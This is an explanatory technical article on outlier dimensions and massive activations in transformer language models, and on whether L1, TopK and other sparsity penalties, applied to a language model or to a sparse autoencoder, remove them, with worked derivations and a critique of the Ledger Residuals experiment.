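# Sparsity penalties and outlier features in language models: what sparse training removes and what it leaves

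## What are outlier features, and what does "sparse training" mean?

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds, for each token, a long list of numbers that its layers update one after another. In most trained models, a few of these numbers, called outliers, are far larger than the rest, by a factor of twenty in some cases and ten thousand in others. Outliers first drew attention as a nuisance in compressing models, and they have since become one in interpretability, the study of what models represent internally. A standard tool in interpretability is the sparsity penalty, a term added to the training loss that pushes most activation values to zero in the hope that each of those that remain means something. The penalty's effect on outliers depends on the type of outlier and on which network is trained with the penalty.

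The list of numbers for one token at one depth is the residual stream, a vector x with d entries: 768 in GPT-2, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a running sum. An attention block, which moves information between tokens, computes an update from the stream and adds it back. A feed-forward block, which works on each token separately, then does the same:

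x ← x + Attention(x)

x ← x + FeedForward(x)

Each block only adds to the residual stream, so a large value that one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it.

Each entry of x is a coordinate, which papers also call a dimension, a channel or a hidden unit. A direction is a fixed mixture of coordinates, and the amount of x along a unit direction v is the dot product v·x. Interpretability researchers mostly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction and seldom to a single coordinate. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) writes an activation vector as a constant plus a weighted sum of such directions and calls each direction a feature. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" for a coordinate, so its "outlier features" are unusually large coordinates, and it doesn't claim that they represent anything. Because the two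 papers use "feature" differently, "outlier" alone is safer as a general term.

Each block receives the stream through a normalisation layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's d entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each coordinate by learned constants. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, the block receives only the relative sizes of a token's entries, not their raw sizes. If one entry is enormous, all the others come out close to zero.

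### Three kinds of outlier

The values below are invented, on roughly the scale of Meta's LLaMA2-7B. Rows are tokens and columns are coordinates.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (first in the text) | 1 | 50 | 3,000 | −2,000 |
| Token 2 | −2 | 51 | 1 | 2 |
| Token 3 | 2 | 49 | −1 | −1 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 52 | 2 | −2 |
| Token 5 | −1 | 48 | −2 | 1 |
| Mean over tokens | 0 | 50 | 600 | −400 |
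| Token 1 minus the mean | 1 | 0 | 2,400 | −1,600 |
| Token 2 minus the mean | −2 | 1 | −599 | 402 |

Coordinate a is ordinary. Coordinate b is an outlier dimension. Its value is near 50 for every token, so it shifts the mean activation. The 3,000 and the −2,000 are massive activations, which are huge values at one token in coordinates that are unremarkable at other tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, where a massive activation is a single number at one token and one coordinate, while an outlier feature, as Dettmers and colleagues use the term, is a whole column.

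The dominant direction, called the first principal component (PC1), is the one along which the rows vary most after we subtract the mean from each. Here PC1 is close to (0, 0, 0.83, −0.55). It mixes c and d, so no single cell shows it, and it accounts for more than 99.999% of the variance. This variance comes from the two massive activations, which always occur at the same token and in the same proportion, so the five centred vectors lie almost on a line.

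The last two rows of the table show the effect of centring. In column b the offset disappears, leaving the small differences between tokens. In columns c and d the spike keeps four fifths of its size, and every other token acquires a value of about −600 or +400. More generally, if a coordinate equals s on a fraction p of tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is ps. Centring changes the coordinate to (1 − p)s on the spiked tokens, so rarer spikes shrink less, and to −ps on the others. The variance stays at p(1 − p)s².

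A rare spike can still dominate the variance of a very wide vector. Suppose one coordinate has a spike of size s = 2,500 on one token in 128, and 4,096 ordinary coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.5. The spiked coordinate has a variance of about 48,000 and the ordinary ones together have about 1,000, so PC1 accounts for about 98% of the total.

"Subtracting the mean" can also refer to a different operation. Centring subtracts each column's average over tokens, whereas LayerNorm works along the rows of the table. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), for instance, subtracts each token's mean over its own coordinates and then scales the vector to unit length. This reduces the size of the first row but leaves an outlier dimension in place. For token 2, it would lower the 51 in column b only to 38 before the scaling.

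Massive activations are a common cause of a dominant direction, but other causes are possible. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) point out that a coordinate could average near zero but vary so much from token to token that it dominates the variance, without having an offset or being confined to a few positions. The coordinates they found in late layers were both far from zero on average and unusually variable, so a real column can belong to two kinds at once.

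### Which measure detects which kind

Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. The hidden state here is the full grid of tokens by coordinates at one layer. In the invented table, the median magnitude is 2. The entries in columns c and d meet the criterion, with ratios of 1,500 and 1,000, but the values near 50 in column b are only about 25 times the median. Because the criterion applies to single entries, it separates massive activations from moderate offsets well.

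Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, uses a different largest-to-median ratio, called the fixed-dimension ratio. Vemula averages each coordinate's absolute value over all tokens, then divides the largest average by the median. Averaging discards information about position, so a coordinate at 50 on every token and a coordinate at 5,000 on one token in a hundred get the same score. The ratio therefore responds to both outlier dimensions and massive activations. To tell them apart, Vemula adds a start-token concentration, which is the coordinate's magnitude on the first token divided by its average magnitude over all tokens. In Vemula's standard model with 290 million parameters, the ratio was 28.3 but the concentration was only 1.01, so the top coordinate was about as large on an average token as on the first. This fits an outlier dimension better than a start-token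 massive activation, although Vemula uses the latter name for it.

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Excess kurtosis is

E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

and equals zero for a normal distribution. When one computes it coordinate by coordinate, across tokens, it ignores a constant offset, because the formula subtracts the mean first. A spike on one token in 128 gives about 123. So kurtosis in this form detects massive activations and is blind to outlier dimensions. If one pools all coordinates into a single distribution, the selectivity goes: a full column at 50 is itself a heavy tail among thousands of small values.

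For the dominant direction the natural measure is PC1's share of the variance,

w₁ = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, in other words the variances along the principal components, largest first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it at the middle block of a range of models, after centring. They found 0.999 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.970 in GPT-2, 0.969 in Llama-3.1-8B, between 0.93 and 0.97 in three Pythia models, and a lower 0.78 and 0.70 in two Gemma-2 models. A high w₁ does not by itself reveal the cause. Delisle and Tan therefore also left out the first position of each text. In Llama the share fell from 97% to 3%, so its dominant direction came almost entirely from massive activations on the first token. In Qwen it stayed at 99.7%, which rules out the first token as the only source there.

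The remaining measure comes from Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compare the length of the mean activation vector μ with the length of the vector σ of per-coordinate standard deviations:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

A large γ means that most of every activation vector is the same constant, which is characteristic of outlier dimensions. Centring brings γ to zero by construction. For columns a and b of the table, γ is 25. Adding columns c and d lowers it to 0.5, because the spike increases ‖σ‖ far more than ‖μ‖. γ can therefore miss an obvious outlier dimension when there is also a massive activation. Simon and colleagues guard against a version of this problem by applying LayerNorm to each token before computing γ, so that differences in overall scale between tokens do not swamp the offset.

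GPT-2 shows why one number is not enough. Simon and colleagues give it as their example of a well-centred model, with γ below 1; Delisle and Tan put it among the most affected, with 97% of its variance on one direction. Both can be right, since one measure concerns a constant and the other concerns what remains once the constant has gone. (Each set of figures comes from a single group in 2026, and nobody has yet replicated either.)

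### How researchers found them

Researchers found the kinds of outlier features one at a time, mostly while studying something else. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) were studying how much of a transformer can be deleted. They searched the learned scales and shifts of the output LayerNorm in BERT, Google's text encoder, for coordinates whose values were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two, numbers 308 and 381. These coordinates are outlier dimensions because up to 95% of tokens in a Wikipedia corpus had abnormally large values there. Zeroing the 48 LayerNorm weights at these two coordinates raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 weights of the same type at random coordinates left it at 2.31.

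Later that year Timkey and van Schijndel found similar coordinates using cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two token vectors are. In two late layers of XLNet, another text model, a single coordinate accounted for 99% or more of the expected similarity between random tokens. In the final layer, coordinate 667 had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions and recommended standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean over tokens and divides by its standard deviation. They also found that the coordinates dominating similarity were not the ones with the most influence on the model's predictions. Their experiment differed from that of Kovaleva and colleagues, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Timkey and van Schijndel chose coordinates by their contribution to similarity and zeroed them in one layer at a time,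 while Kovaleva and colleagues chose them by LayerNorm weights and zeroed them in every layer at once.

Dettmers and colleagues encountered outliers while trying to store models in 8-bit numbers. Eight bits provide about 250 levels, and if the largest value sets the scale, one very large value leaves only a few levels for all the others. They tracked coordinates whose magnitude reached 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of sequence positions. As models grew to about 6 billion parameters, the outliers gradually spread to more layers. Near 6.7 billion, they appeared in all layers and at 75% of positions. At that size, a single sequence contained about 150,000 outlier values, in only six coordinates.

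Sun and colleagues named massive activations in 2024. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest measured 2,622 against a median of 0.2, and a short input with about 40,000 activations contained at most four of them. LLaMA2-13B has them only on the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them on further punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-7B they appear abruptly in layer 2, but *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that in some other models, such as Phi-2 and OPT, they build up over many layers. Sun and colleagues also applied a version of the 2022 criterion for outlier features to their two LLaMA2 models. They found 10 and 25 outlier features and reported that none shared a coordinate with a massive activation. This is the best evidence that outlier features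 and massive activations are distinct phenomena, though it covers only two models of one family.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, also find that outlier dimensions can occur without massive activations. They count a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median activation over 50,000 text fragments falls among the top 1% of values in its layer. The last layers of eight models contained between 4 and 38 such coordinates and no massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that one fixed coordinate in the input to a particular feed-forward layer controls whether a massive activation appears on a token. This finding also comes from a single group and has not been replicated. Researchers disagree more about what the outliers do for the model.

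Researchers do not yet use these terms consistently. Delisle and Tan, for example, describe massive activations as outlier dimensions, although Sun and colleagues argued that the two are different. When a paper claims to have removed "the outliers", the measure it used is a better guide to what was removed than the word itself.

### Penalising the model, or describing it

When applied to activations, "sparse training" has two meanings, which Bricken and colleagues present as competing solutions to the same problem. A network seems to represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own mixture of neurons, which they call superposition. One solution is to prevent superposition during training by using a penalty or a hard limit to keep few neurons active at a time. The other is to train the network as usual and separate the mixtures into features afterwards.

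With a penalty on the language model, the training objective becomes

prediction loss + λ · Σ|aᵢ|

where the aᵢ are activations inside the model and λ sets the strength. The sum of absolute values is the L1 penalty. Its gradient reaches the model's own weights, so the model may come out with different activations, including different outliers. Vemula's experiment belongs here: it penalises writes to one part of the residual stream while the model learns.

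Bricken and colleagues tried this route, including models with only one neuron active at a time, and gave it up. Superposition disappeared, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain the failure with a calculation. Suppose four equally likely inputs A, B, C and D each determine the next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The model therefore does better when the neuron is ambiguous. This argument is about how readable neurons are and doesn't address what happens to outliers.

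The alternative is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of a finished model. Bricken and colleagues fitted theirs to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer; Gao and colleagues worked on the residual stream and went as far as GPT-4, with 16 million dictionary entries. In its general form an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

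x̂ = W_dec z + b

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · R(z)

The encoder W_enc turns the d entries of x into n numbers z, with n usually several times d or more. The function σ (here an activation function, unrelated to the standard deviations above) makes most of them zero. Each of the n positions is a latent, and the matching column of the decoder W_dec is its direction. The reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus the bias b. Because b is the same for every token, it can absorb the constant 50 of an outlier dimension but not a massive activation, which the latents have to reconstruct.

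The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with L1 sets negative values to zero and charges λ times the sum of the rest, so that R(z) = ‖z‖₁.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the others, with no penalty term; the number of nonzero latents, L0, is then simply k.
- JumpReLU zeroes every value below a threshold that it learns separately for each latent.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also tests two relatives of TopK, BatchTopK and HierarchicalTopK, within the same equations.

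In all of these the language model is frozen, and training updates only W_enc, W_dec and the biases. If the model puts 3,000 in coordinate c on the first token, it still does so after any amount of SAE training, under any penalty. Training changes only which latents reconstruct that value and how accurately. Researchers often test the quality of x̂ by substituting it for x inside the model. Later layers then receive altered activations, but the model's weights stay the same. Filtering the SAE's training data doesn't change the model either. According to Delisle and Tan, the training set for Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, excluded activations of extreme length. The SAEs therefore weren't trained on the massive activations, but the Qwen models still produce them.

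## Why does an L1 penalty spare the largest activations?

An L1 penalty increases by the same amount when an activation rises from 0 to 1 as when it rises from 99 to 100. It therefore pushes every nonzero value towards zero with equal strength, which is enough to eliminate small values but barely changes very large ones. This holds whether the penalty applies to a language model's own activations or to an SAE's latents, although the ways of avoiding the penalty differ.

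### Soft thresholding

The simplest case has a single number. Suppose the best value of an activation without any penalty is a, and moving away from a costs half the squared distance. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, the best value z minimises

½(z − a)² + λ|z|

Take a positive a. A negative z lies further from a than its mirror image and incurs the same penalty, so the best z is zero or positive. For positive z the slope of the expression is z − a + λ, which vanishes at z = a − λ. That point is positive only if a is larger than λ. Otherwise the expression rises all the way from zero, and the minimum is at z = 0. A negative a gives the mirror image, so in general

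z = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0)

This rule is called soft thresholding, and *A survey of sparse representation* (2016) derives it using the same cases. With λ = 0.5, the values (100, 1, 0.3) become (99.5, 0.5, 0), which are reductions of 0.5%, 50% and 100%.

A squared penalty, λz²/2, has slope λz, so it pushes harder on larger values. The same calculation gives z = a/(1 + λ), which turns the three values into (66.7, 0.67, 0.2). All three shrink by a third, and none reaches zero. The ratio between the first two stays at 100, whereas L1 raises it to 199. L1 can therefore make an outlier look more extreme by the largest-to-median ratio, the usual test for massive activations, because it lowers the median and barely changes the outlier.

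L1 shrinks large values as little as a convex penalty can. *Sparse Signal Estimation by Maximally Sparse Convex Optimization* (2013) shows that under a convex penalty, the gap between the original activation a and the shrunken value z cannot narrow as a grows, and that soft thresholding, which L1 produces, is the extreme case where the gap stays constant. Shrinking large values less than this requires a non-convex penalty, such as λ·log(1 + |z|). With λ = 0.5, this penalty reduces an activation of 100 to about 99.995 and sets an activation of 0.3 to zero.

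In an SAE, soft thresholding is exact when the decoder columns have unit length and are at right angles. The squared error then splits into one problem per latent, where *a* is the component of x − b along that latent's column. The threshold is λ/2 because the SAE objective has no factor of ½. A ReLU encoder can apply this rule with a negative bias, as *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) points out. In practice an SAE has more latents than x has coordinates, so its columns can't all be at right angles and the rule is only approximate. Gao and colleagues and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) have still measured the constant subtraction in trained SAEs.

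### Concentration is cheap at a fixed length

Soft thresholding treats each value separately, but one can also compare the penalty on whole vectors. The sum of absolute values alone does not favour concentration, since (0, 1, 3, 5), (0, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 0, 0, 9) all sum to 9. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures against six criteria. One of these, "Robin Hood", requires sparsity to fall when a large entry gives part of its value to a smaller one. L1 fails this criterion, and they use the first two vectors as a counterexample because moving 1 from the largest entry to the second leaves the sum unchanged.

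If something holds the vector's Euclidean length fixed, however, the L1 penalty is smallest when a single entry is nonzero. If the length is 1, a vector with one nonzero entry has an L1 norm of 1. A vector of the same length spread evenly over d coordinates has entries of 1/√d, which sum to √d, so its L1 norm is 64 for d = 4,096. The square of the L1 norm equals the sum of squares, here 1, plus cross terms that are never negative, so the norm is at least 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that it is at most √d.

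In an SAE, the reconstruction error keeps the length roughly fixed, since x̂ has to be about as long as x. In a language model, a normalisation layer can fix the length. RMSNorm, before its learned scales, gives every vector a length of √d. With d = 4,096, an L1 penalty on the normalised vector would be 64 if only one entry were nonzero and 4,096 if all entries had the same magnitude.

The L1 penalty also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating a vector can concentrate evenly spread values in one coordinate without changing the vector's length, and the model's predictions need not change if the rest of the network rotates to match. If a dominant direction is spread over thousands of coordinates, moving it onto one of them would lower the penalty, and it would then look like an outlier dimension or a massive activation. This follows from the formula, but whether training ever finds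 such a rotation is an empirical question.

Several measures of sparsity compare vectors as if they had the same Euclidean length. *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019) divides the Euclidean norm by the L1 norm, which gives 1 for a vector with a single nonzero entry and the minimum for a uniform vector. Hoyer's measure uses the same two norms but is scaled to run from 0 for equal entries to 1 for a single nonzero entry. Hurley and Rickard also treat a vector with a single nonzero entry as the sparsest possible, and their "Bill Gates" criterion requires sparsity to keep rising as one entry grows without limit.

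Kurtosis meets that criterion. Taken over the coordinates of one vector, and without subtracting the mean, it is

K = d · Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)²

(Hurley and Rickard's definition of kurtosis omits the factor d.) K is 1 when all entries have equal magnitude, d when only one entry is nonzero, and d/m when m entries are equal and the rest are zero. At a fixed L2 norm, the vector with the highest kurtosis therefore also has the smallest L1 penalty. Research on outliers treats high kurtosis as a warning sign. *S2D* (2026) takes excess kurtosis above 100 as a sign of outlier channels, and *FROST* (2026) reports average kurtosis and the largest magnitude as measures of outliers.

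A rise in kurtosis (K) after sparse training could mean either that the activations became sparser or that one of them became an extreme outlier. In a vector of 4,096 entries, K is about 100 if 41 entries are equal and the rest are zero, which is a good sparse code. K is also about 100 if one entry is 27 times the standard deviation of the other 4,095 and those are normally distributed, although that vector is hardly sparse at all.

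### What a rare spike contributes to the penalty

A penalty on a language model is an average over tokens, which dilutes a massive activation further. Take again a spike of 2,500 on one token in 128, alongside 4,096 ordinary coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the ordinary values follow a normal distribution, the average costs per token are:

| Quantity summed | From the spike | From ordinary coordinates | Spike's share |
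|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values (L1) | 20 | 1,634 | 1.2% |
| Squares | 48,828 | 1,024 | 98% |
| Fourth powers | 3 × 10¹¹ | 768 | over 99.9999% |

The spike accounts for almost all the variance but only about a hundredth of the L1 penalty. Removing it would lower the penalty less than shrinking every ordinary value by 2%. An outlier dimension that sits at 50 on every token would add 50 per token to the penalty, two and a half times as much as the spike, despite being fifty times smaller. In this example, removing a constant offset therefore lowers the penalty more than removing a rare spike. The figures are calculated from invented values, but the ordering depends only on how rare and how large the spike is.

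### Evading the penalty by rescaling

A network can lower its L1 penalty without becoming sparser. Suppose an activation z feeds into the next layer through a weight w. Dividing z by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves their product unchanged but divides the penalty on z by 1,000. This works if the earlier weights can produce the smaller z without changing its pattern across inputs, and if nothing penalizes large weights. The first condition holds exactly with ReLU, because scaling its input by a positive number scales its output by the same factor. It holds only approximately with GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

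Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, limits how far the network can avoid the L1 penalty by shrinking an activation z and enlarging the weight w that multiplies it, but it doesn't make the penalty proportional to the contribution c = wz again. If the total penalty is λz + μw² and the network must keep c fixed, substituting w = c/z and minimising over z gives a lowest penalty proportional to c to the power ⅔. Doubling a contribution then raises its penalty by only about 59%, so a large contribution is penalised less per unit than a small one. By this derivation, L1 on activations combined with weight decay penalises large contributions less, relative to small ones, than L1 alone does.

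In SAEs, the decoder columns correspond to w. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) describes a trivial way to lower the loss when column lengths are unconstrained, which is to shrink the latents and grow the columns. The standard remedy is to hold every column at unit length, as Bricken and colleagues did, and as Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) did in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. A latent can then shrink only if its contribution to x̂ shrinks too.

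Another option is to penalize each latent by λ‖w‖z, where ‖w‖ is the length of its column, so that rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged. Dorrell proves that this version has the same optimal solutions as the unit-length version, up to scale, so any practical difference must come from how easily training reaches them.

Even with the columns fixed, the effect of λ depends on the scale of the data. If one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's, the same λ removes one-tenth as large a share of them. Similarly, Deng and colleagues rejected the final loss value as a measure of sparsity across models and layers because rescaling the activations changes it.

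Training can lower the penalty more easily in the residual stream, without larger weights. If the token embeddings (the vectors that start the stream) and everything the blocks write to it shrink by a factor of 100, the whole stream becomes 100 times smaller and the L1 penalty falls by 99%. The normalisation layers before each block and, in the usual design, before the final output restore the stream's size. The blocks therefore receive the same inputs and the model makes the same predictions, apart from small differences due to numerical precision and the tiny constant these layers add to avoid dividing by zero. Weight decay doesn't discourage this, because the blocks' output weights shrink too. A penalty on the normalised vector can't be lowered this way, because normalisation fixes the vector's length.

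Shrinking all activations by the same factor does not change the ratios between them. If they shrank by a factor of 100, LLaMA2-7B's peak would drop from 2,622 to 26, well below the threshold for a massive activation, but it would still be about 13,000 times the median. Kurtosis, γ, and PC1's share of the variance would also stay the same. A lower L1 norm or a lower peak is therefore not enough to show that sparse training has removed outliers.

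### Penalties that ignore size, and penalties that target it

L0 counts nonzero values regardless of their magnitude. If keeping a value a adds μ to the loss and dropping it adds a²/2, the loss is minimized by leaving a unchanged when |a| exceeds √(2μ) and setting it to zero otherwise. *Learning Topology and Dynamics of Large Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) lists this rule, called hard thresholding, alongside soft thresholding, the rule for L1. Adding a squared penalty to L0 gives a hybrid rule that shrinks all surviving values by the same factor.

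L0 is hard to train with directly. Hurley and Rickard note that its derivative carries no information, because a tiny value counts as much as a huge one. TopK avoids this problem by fixing the count at k, and it keeps the selected values at full size. In a TopK SAE, a latent with a value of 2,500 takes up one of the k places, as does a latent with a value of 2, and lowering k would remove the largest value last. Rescaling all latents together doesn't make the limit easier to meet, because it doesn't change their number or order.

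At least when a vector's length is fixed, a penalty discourages large values only if it grows faster than their squares. At unit length, the sum of |xᵢ|^q is 1 for a spike (one nonzero entry) and d^(1 − q/2) for an even spread (d entries of equal magnitude). With d = 4,096, the even spread's penalty is 64 at q = 1, 1 at q = 2 and 1/4,096 at q = 4, so the penalty is lower for the spike when q is below 2 and for the even spread when q is above 2. Khan and Stavness (2019), in *Sparseout*, observed the same reversal in an autoencoder with 512 hidden units trained on images of handwritten digits. They varied q through a form of random noise that is equivalent to such a penalty in simpler models. The hidden activations became sparser by Hoyer's measure when q was below 2 and denser when it was above 2.

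*TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses q = 4 to prevent outliers in transformers. Its penalty averages (|x|/τ)⁴ over the outputs of all blocks, with τ = 3 in most experiments. Before averaging, a value at half of τ adds 0.0625, a value at τ adds 1, and a value at ten times τ adds 10,000. Extreme activations therefore dominate the penalty, while ordinary ones add almost nothing. At a fixed length, the fourth-power penalty is the same as a penalty on K, up to a constant. When the length can change, the two differ because uniform shrinkage lowers the fourth powers but leaves K unchanged.

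A maximum-norm penalty, λ·max|zᵢ|, acts only on the largest value. At λ = 0.5 it reduces the 100 by 0.5, the same amount as L1, but leaves the other two values unchanged. λ can therefore be much larger without shrinking them. At λ = 99 the maximum norm gives (1, 1, 0.3), while L1 gives (1, 0, 0) because it sets the other two values to zero before it brings the outlier down to 1. Clipping imposes a limit directly by replacing any value above a cap with the cap.

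The table applies each method to (100, 1, 0.3), using the same squared-distance cost as before wherever there is a penalty.

| Method | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.5 | (99.5, 0.5, 0) | derived above; rule also in *A survey of sparse representation* |
| Squared, λ = 0.5 | (66.7, 0.67, 0.2) | derived above |
| L0, μ = 0.125 | (100, 1, 0) | derived above; rule also in *Learning Topology and Dynamics of Large Recurrent Neural Networks* |
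| TopK, k = 2 | (100, 1, 0) | definition |
| Maximum norm, λ = 99 | (1, 1, 0.3) | direct calculation |
| Fourth power, 0.5 · (z/3)⁴ | (15.1, 0.98, 0.3) | penalty from Liang and colleagues; direct calculation |
| Clipping at 3 | (3, 1, 0.3) | definition |

### The task loss decides what a large value is worth

All of these results assume that moving a value away from *a* adds half the squared distance to the loss. This is nearly true in an SAE, because its training loss uses squared reconstruction error. Failing to reconstruct a spike of 2,500 adds about 6 million to the loss on that token, far more than the L1 penalty at any ordinary λ.

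A language model has no such target for its activations and is trained instead to minimise prediction error. Under an L1 penalty, an activation that can vary freely settles where reducing it by one more unit would raise the prediction loss by λ. If an activation of 2,600 is no more useful than one of 200, even a weak L1 penalty will eventually bring it down to 200, but if the prediction loss rises steeply as the value falls, the activation will survive much stronger penalties than L1. Real activations also can't vary one at a time, since the same weights produce them on every token. Soft thresholding explains why L1 puts little pressure on a model to remove an outlier, but it cannot predict whether the outlier will survive.

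*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) capped the residual stream of a transformer during training. With a cap of 100 or lower, training diverged early. With a cap of 1,000, the loss spiked frequently and ended 0.006 higher than without a cap. Large values evidently helped that model, though the result comes from one group and has not yet been replicated. They may not be indispensable, since Liang and colleagues report language models that keep their peaks near 20 and predict at least as well as their baselines. The two methods differ in their gradients. An ordinary clip has zero gradient above the cap, so it provides no signal for adjusting the weights to bring the value down, whereas the fourth-power penalty has its steepest gradient there.

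## Does training a language model for sparsity remove its outliers?

There is no evidence so far that training for sparsity removes outliers, but only one of the experiments below measured them closely enough to tell. Vemula trained small transformers with a sparsity penalty on part of the residual stream, and that part still developed an outlier. Other researchers have made a model's feed-forward activations or weights sparse, mostly to speed the model up or make it easier to interpret. Their papers show how sparse the models became, but not what happened to outliers in the residual stream.

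### A residual stream in two parts

In a standard transformer, the blocks use the residual stream as working memory, and the model also computes its prediction from it. Vemula tested the idea that outliers are a by-product of this double role. On this view, a model needs a few large, stable values to keep later writes from obscuring its answer, so a model that stores its answer separately should not need them.

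Vemula's architecture, Ledger Residuals, therefore keeps two vectors for each token. The scratch stream D starts as the token's embedding, and the commitment stream C starts at zero. For each attention or feed-forward block f, the updates are

u = RMSNorm(D + λ ⊙ C)

D ← D − βₑ ⊙ (k·D)k + β_w ⊙ g(f(u))

C ← C + c · P(D)

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The block reads the scratch stream plus a small, learned share of the commitment stream. The second update erases the part of D that lies along a learned direction k and then writes the block's output. The third adds a copy of the new D to C, scaled by a gate c between 0 and 1. (Both g and P are learned maps that start as the identity.) No block can erase anything from C. The model predicts from RMSNorm(C + γD), and γ falls to zero during training, so by the end the prediction depends on C alone.

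This architecture reduces to a standard transformer at one setting of the gates. Vemula confirmed that the two produce outputs within 0.001 of each other at that setting.

Vemula compared four configurations, all trained on the same educational web text. One was a standard transformer. Another added QK-normalisation, which normalises the query and key vectors whose dot products set the attention weights. Earlier work had found that this shrinks outliers. The other two used Ledger Residuals, one with a light sparsity penalty on commitments and one with a penalty six times stronger. Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters but used the stronger penalty only at the larger size.

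The table gives the results at 290 million parameters. Persistence is the share of layers in which the top coordinate is the largest outlier. The ratio is the fixed-dimension ratio, which is the largest average magnitude of any coordinate divided by the median. The final column, which is not in Vemula's paper, is this ratio multiplied by the start-token concentration. It estimates the top coordinate's magnitude on the first token as a multiple of the median coordinate's average magnitude.

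| Stream | Top coordinate | Persistence | Ratio | Start-token concentration | Ratio × concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 828 | 0.92 | 28.3 | 1.01 | 29 |
| Standard with QK-normalisation | 550 | 0.50 | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| Ledger, scratch stream D | 22 | 0.50 | 17.8 | 2.63 | 47 |
| Ledger, commitment stream C | 22 | 0.58 | 7.0 | 3.36 | 24 |
| Ledger, C with the stronger penalty | 22 | 0.96 | 6.3 | 4.69 | 30 |

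The separate answer stream developed an outlier too. Its top coordinate was 22, the same as in the scratch stream, and was more than three times as large on the first token as on average. Under the stronger penalty, persistence rose from 0.58 to 0.96 and concentration from 3.36 to 4.69. Results were similar in the smaller model, with a ratio of 13 and a concentration of 3.04 in C, again on the same coordinate as in D. Vemula concludes that models rely on the outlier and will rebuild it in whichever stream they predict from, and that sparsity pressure only intensifies it.

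### What the stronger penalty changed

That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. The penalty acts on the gate c, which multiplies every coordinate of P(D) by the same number. Vemula gives no formula for the penalty but describes it as a limit on how often the model may commit. An L1 penalty on the coordinates of C would increase the training loss in proportion to the size of coordinate 22. A penalty on c adds the same amount whether or not P(D) contains an outlier, so it does not specifically discourage outliers.

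If the penalty is proportional to c, shrinking every gate by the same factor may also reduce it without making the model sparser, just as rescaling does for an L1 penalty on the residual stream. The figures changed between the two penalty strengths, so rescaling cannot be the only effect, though Vemula trained only one seed per configuration and some of the change may be chance.

Making fewer commitments should by itself raise persistence, which may explain the increase. C only accumulates, so it stays the same through any layer where the model commits nothing. If a model made a single commitment, in an early layer, C would be identical in every later layer. The same coordinate would always rank first, and persistence would be close to 1 whatever that coordinate did for the model.

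Copying could also explain why C has the outlier. C is a weighted sum of versions of D, and D had a pronounced outlier on coordinate 22 that no penalty discouraged. Since P starts as the identity, the outlier passes into C unless training changes P to filter it out, which should happen only if the outlier makes predictions worse. Vemula uses the word "rebuilds" for this process, but plain copying fits the numbers just as well.

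The higher start-token concentration is better evidence for Vemula's view, because neither uniform rescaling nor the arithmetic of persistence would produce it. By the estimate in the last column, the first-token value rose by about a quarter relative to the median coordinate. But concentration is a ratio, so it can rise either because the first-token value grew or because the values on other tokens shrank, and the published figures do not separate the two. The largest-to-median ratio fell slightly, from 7.0 to 6.3, so whether the outlier became "stronger" depends on the measure.

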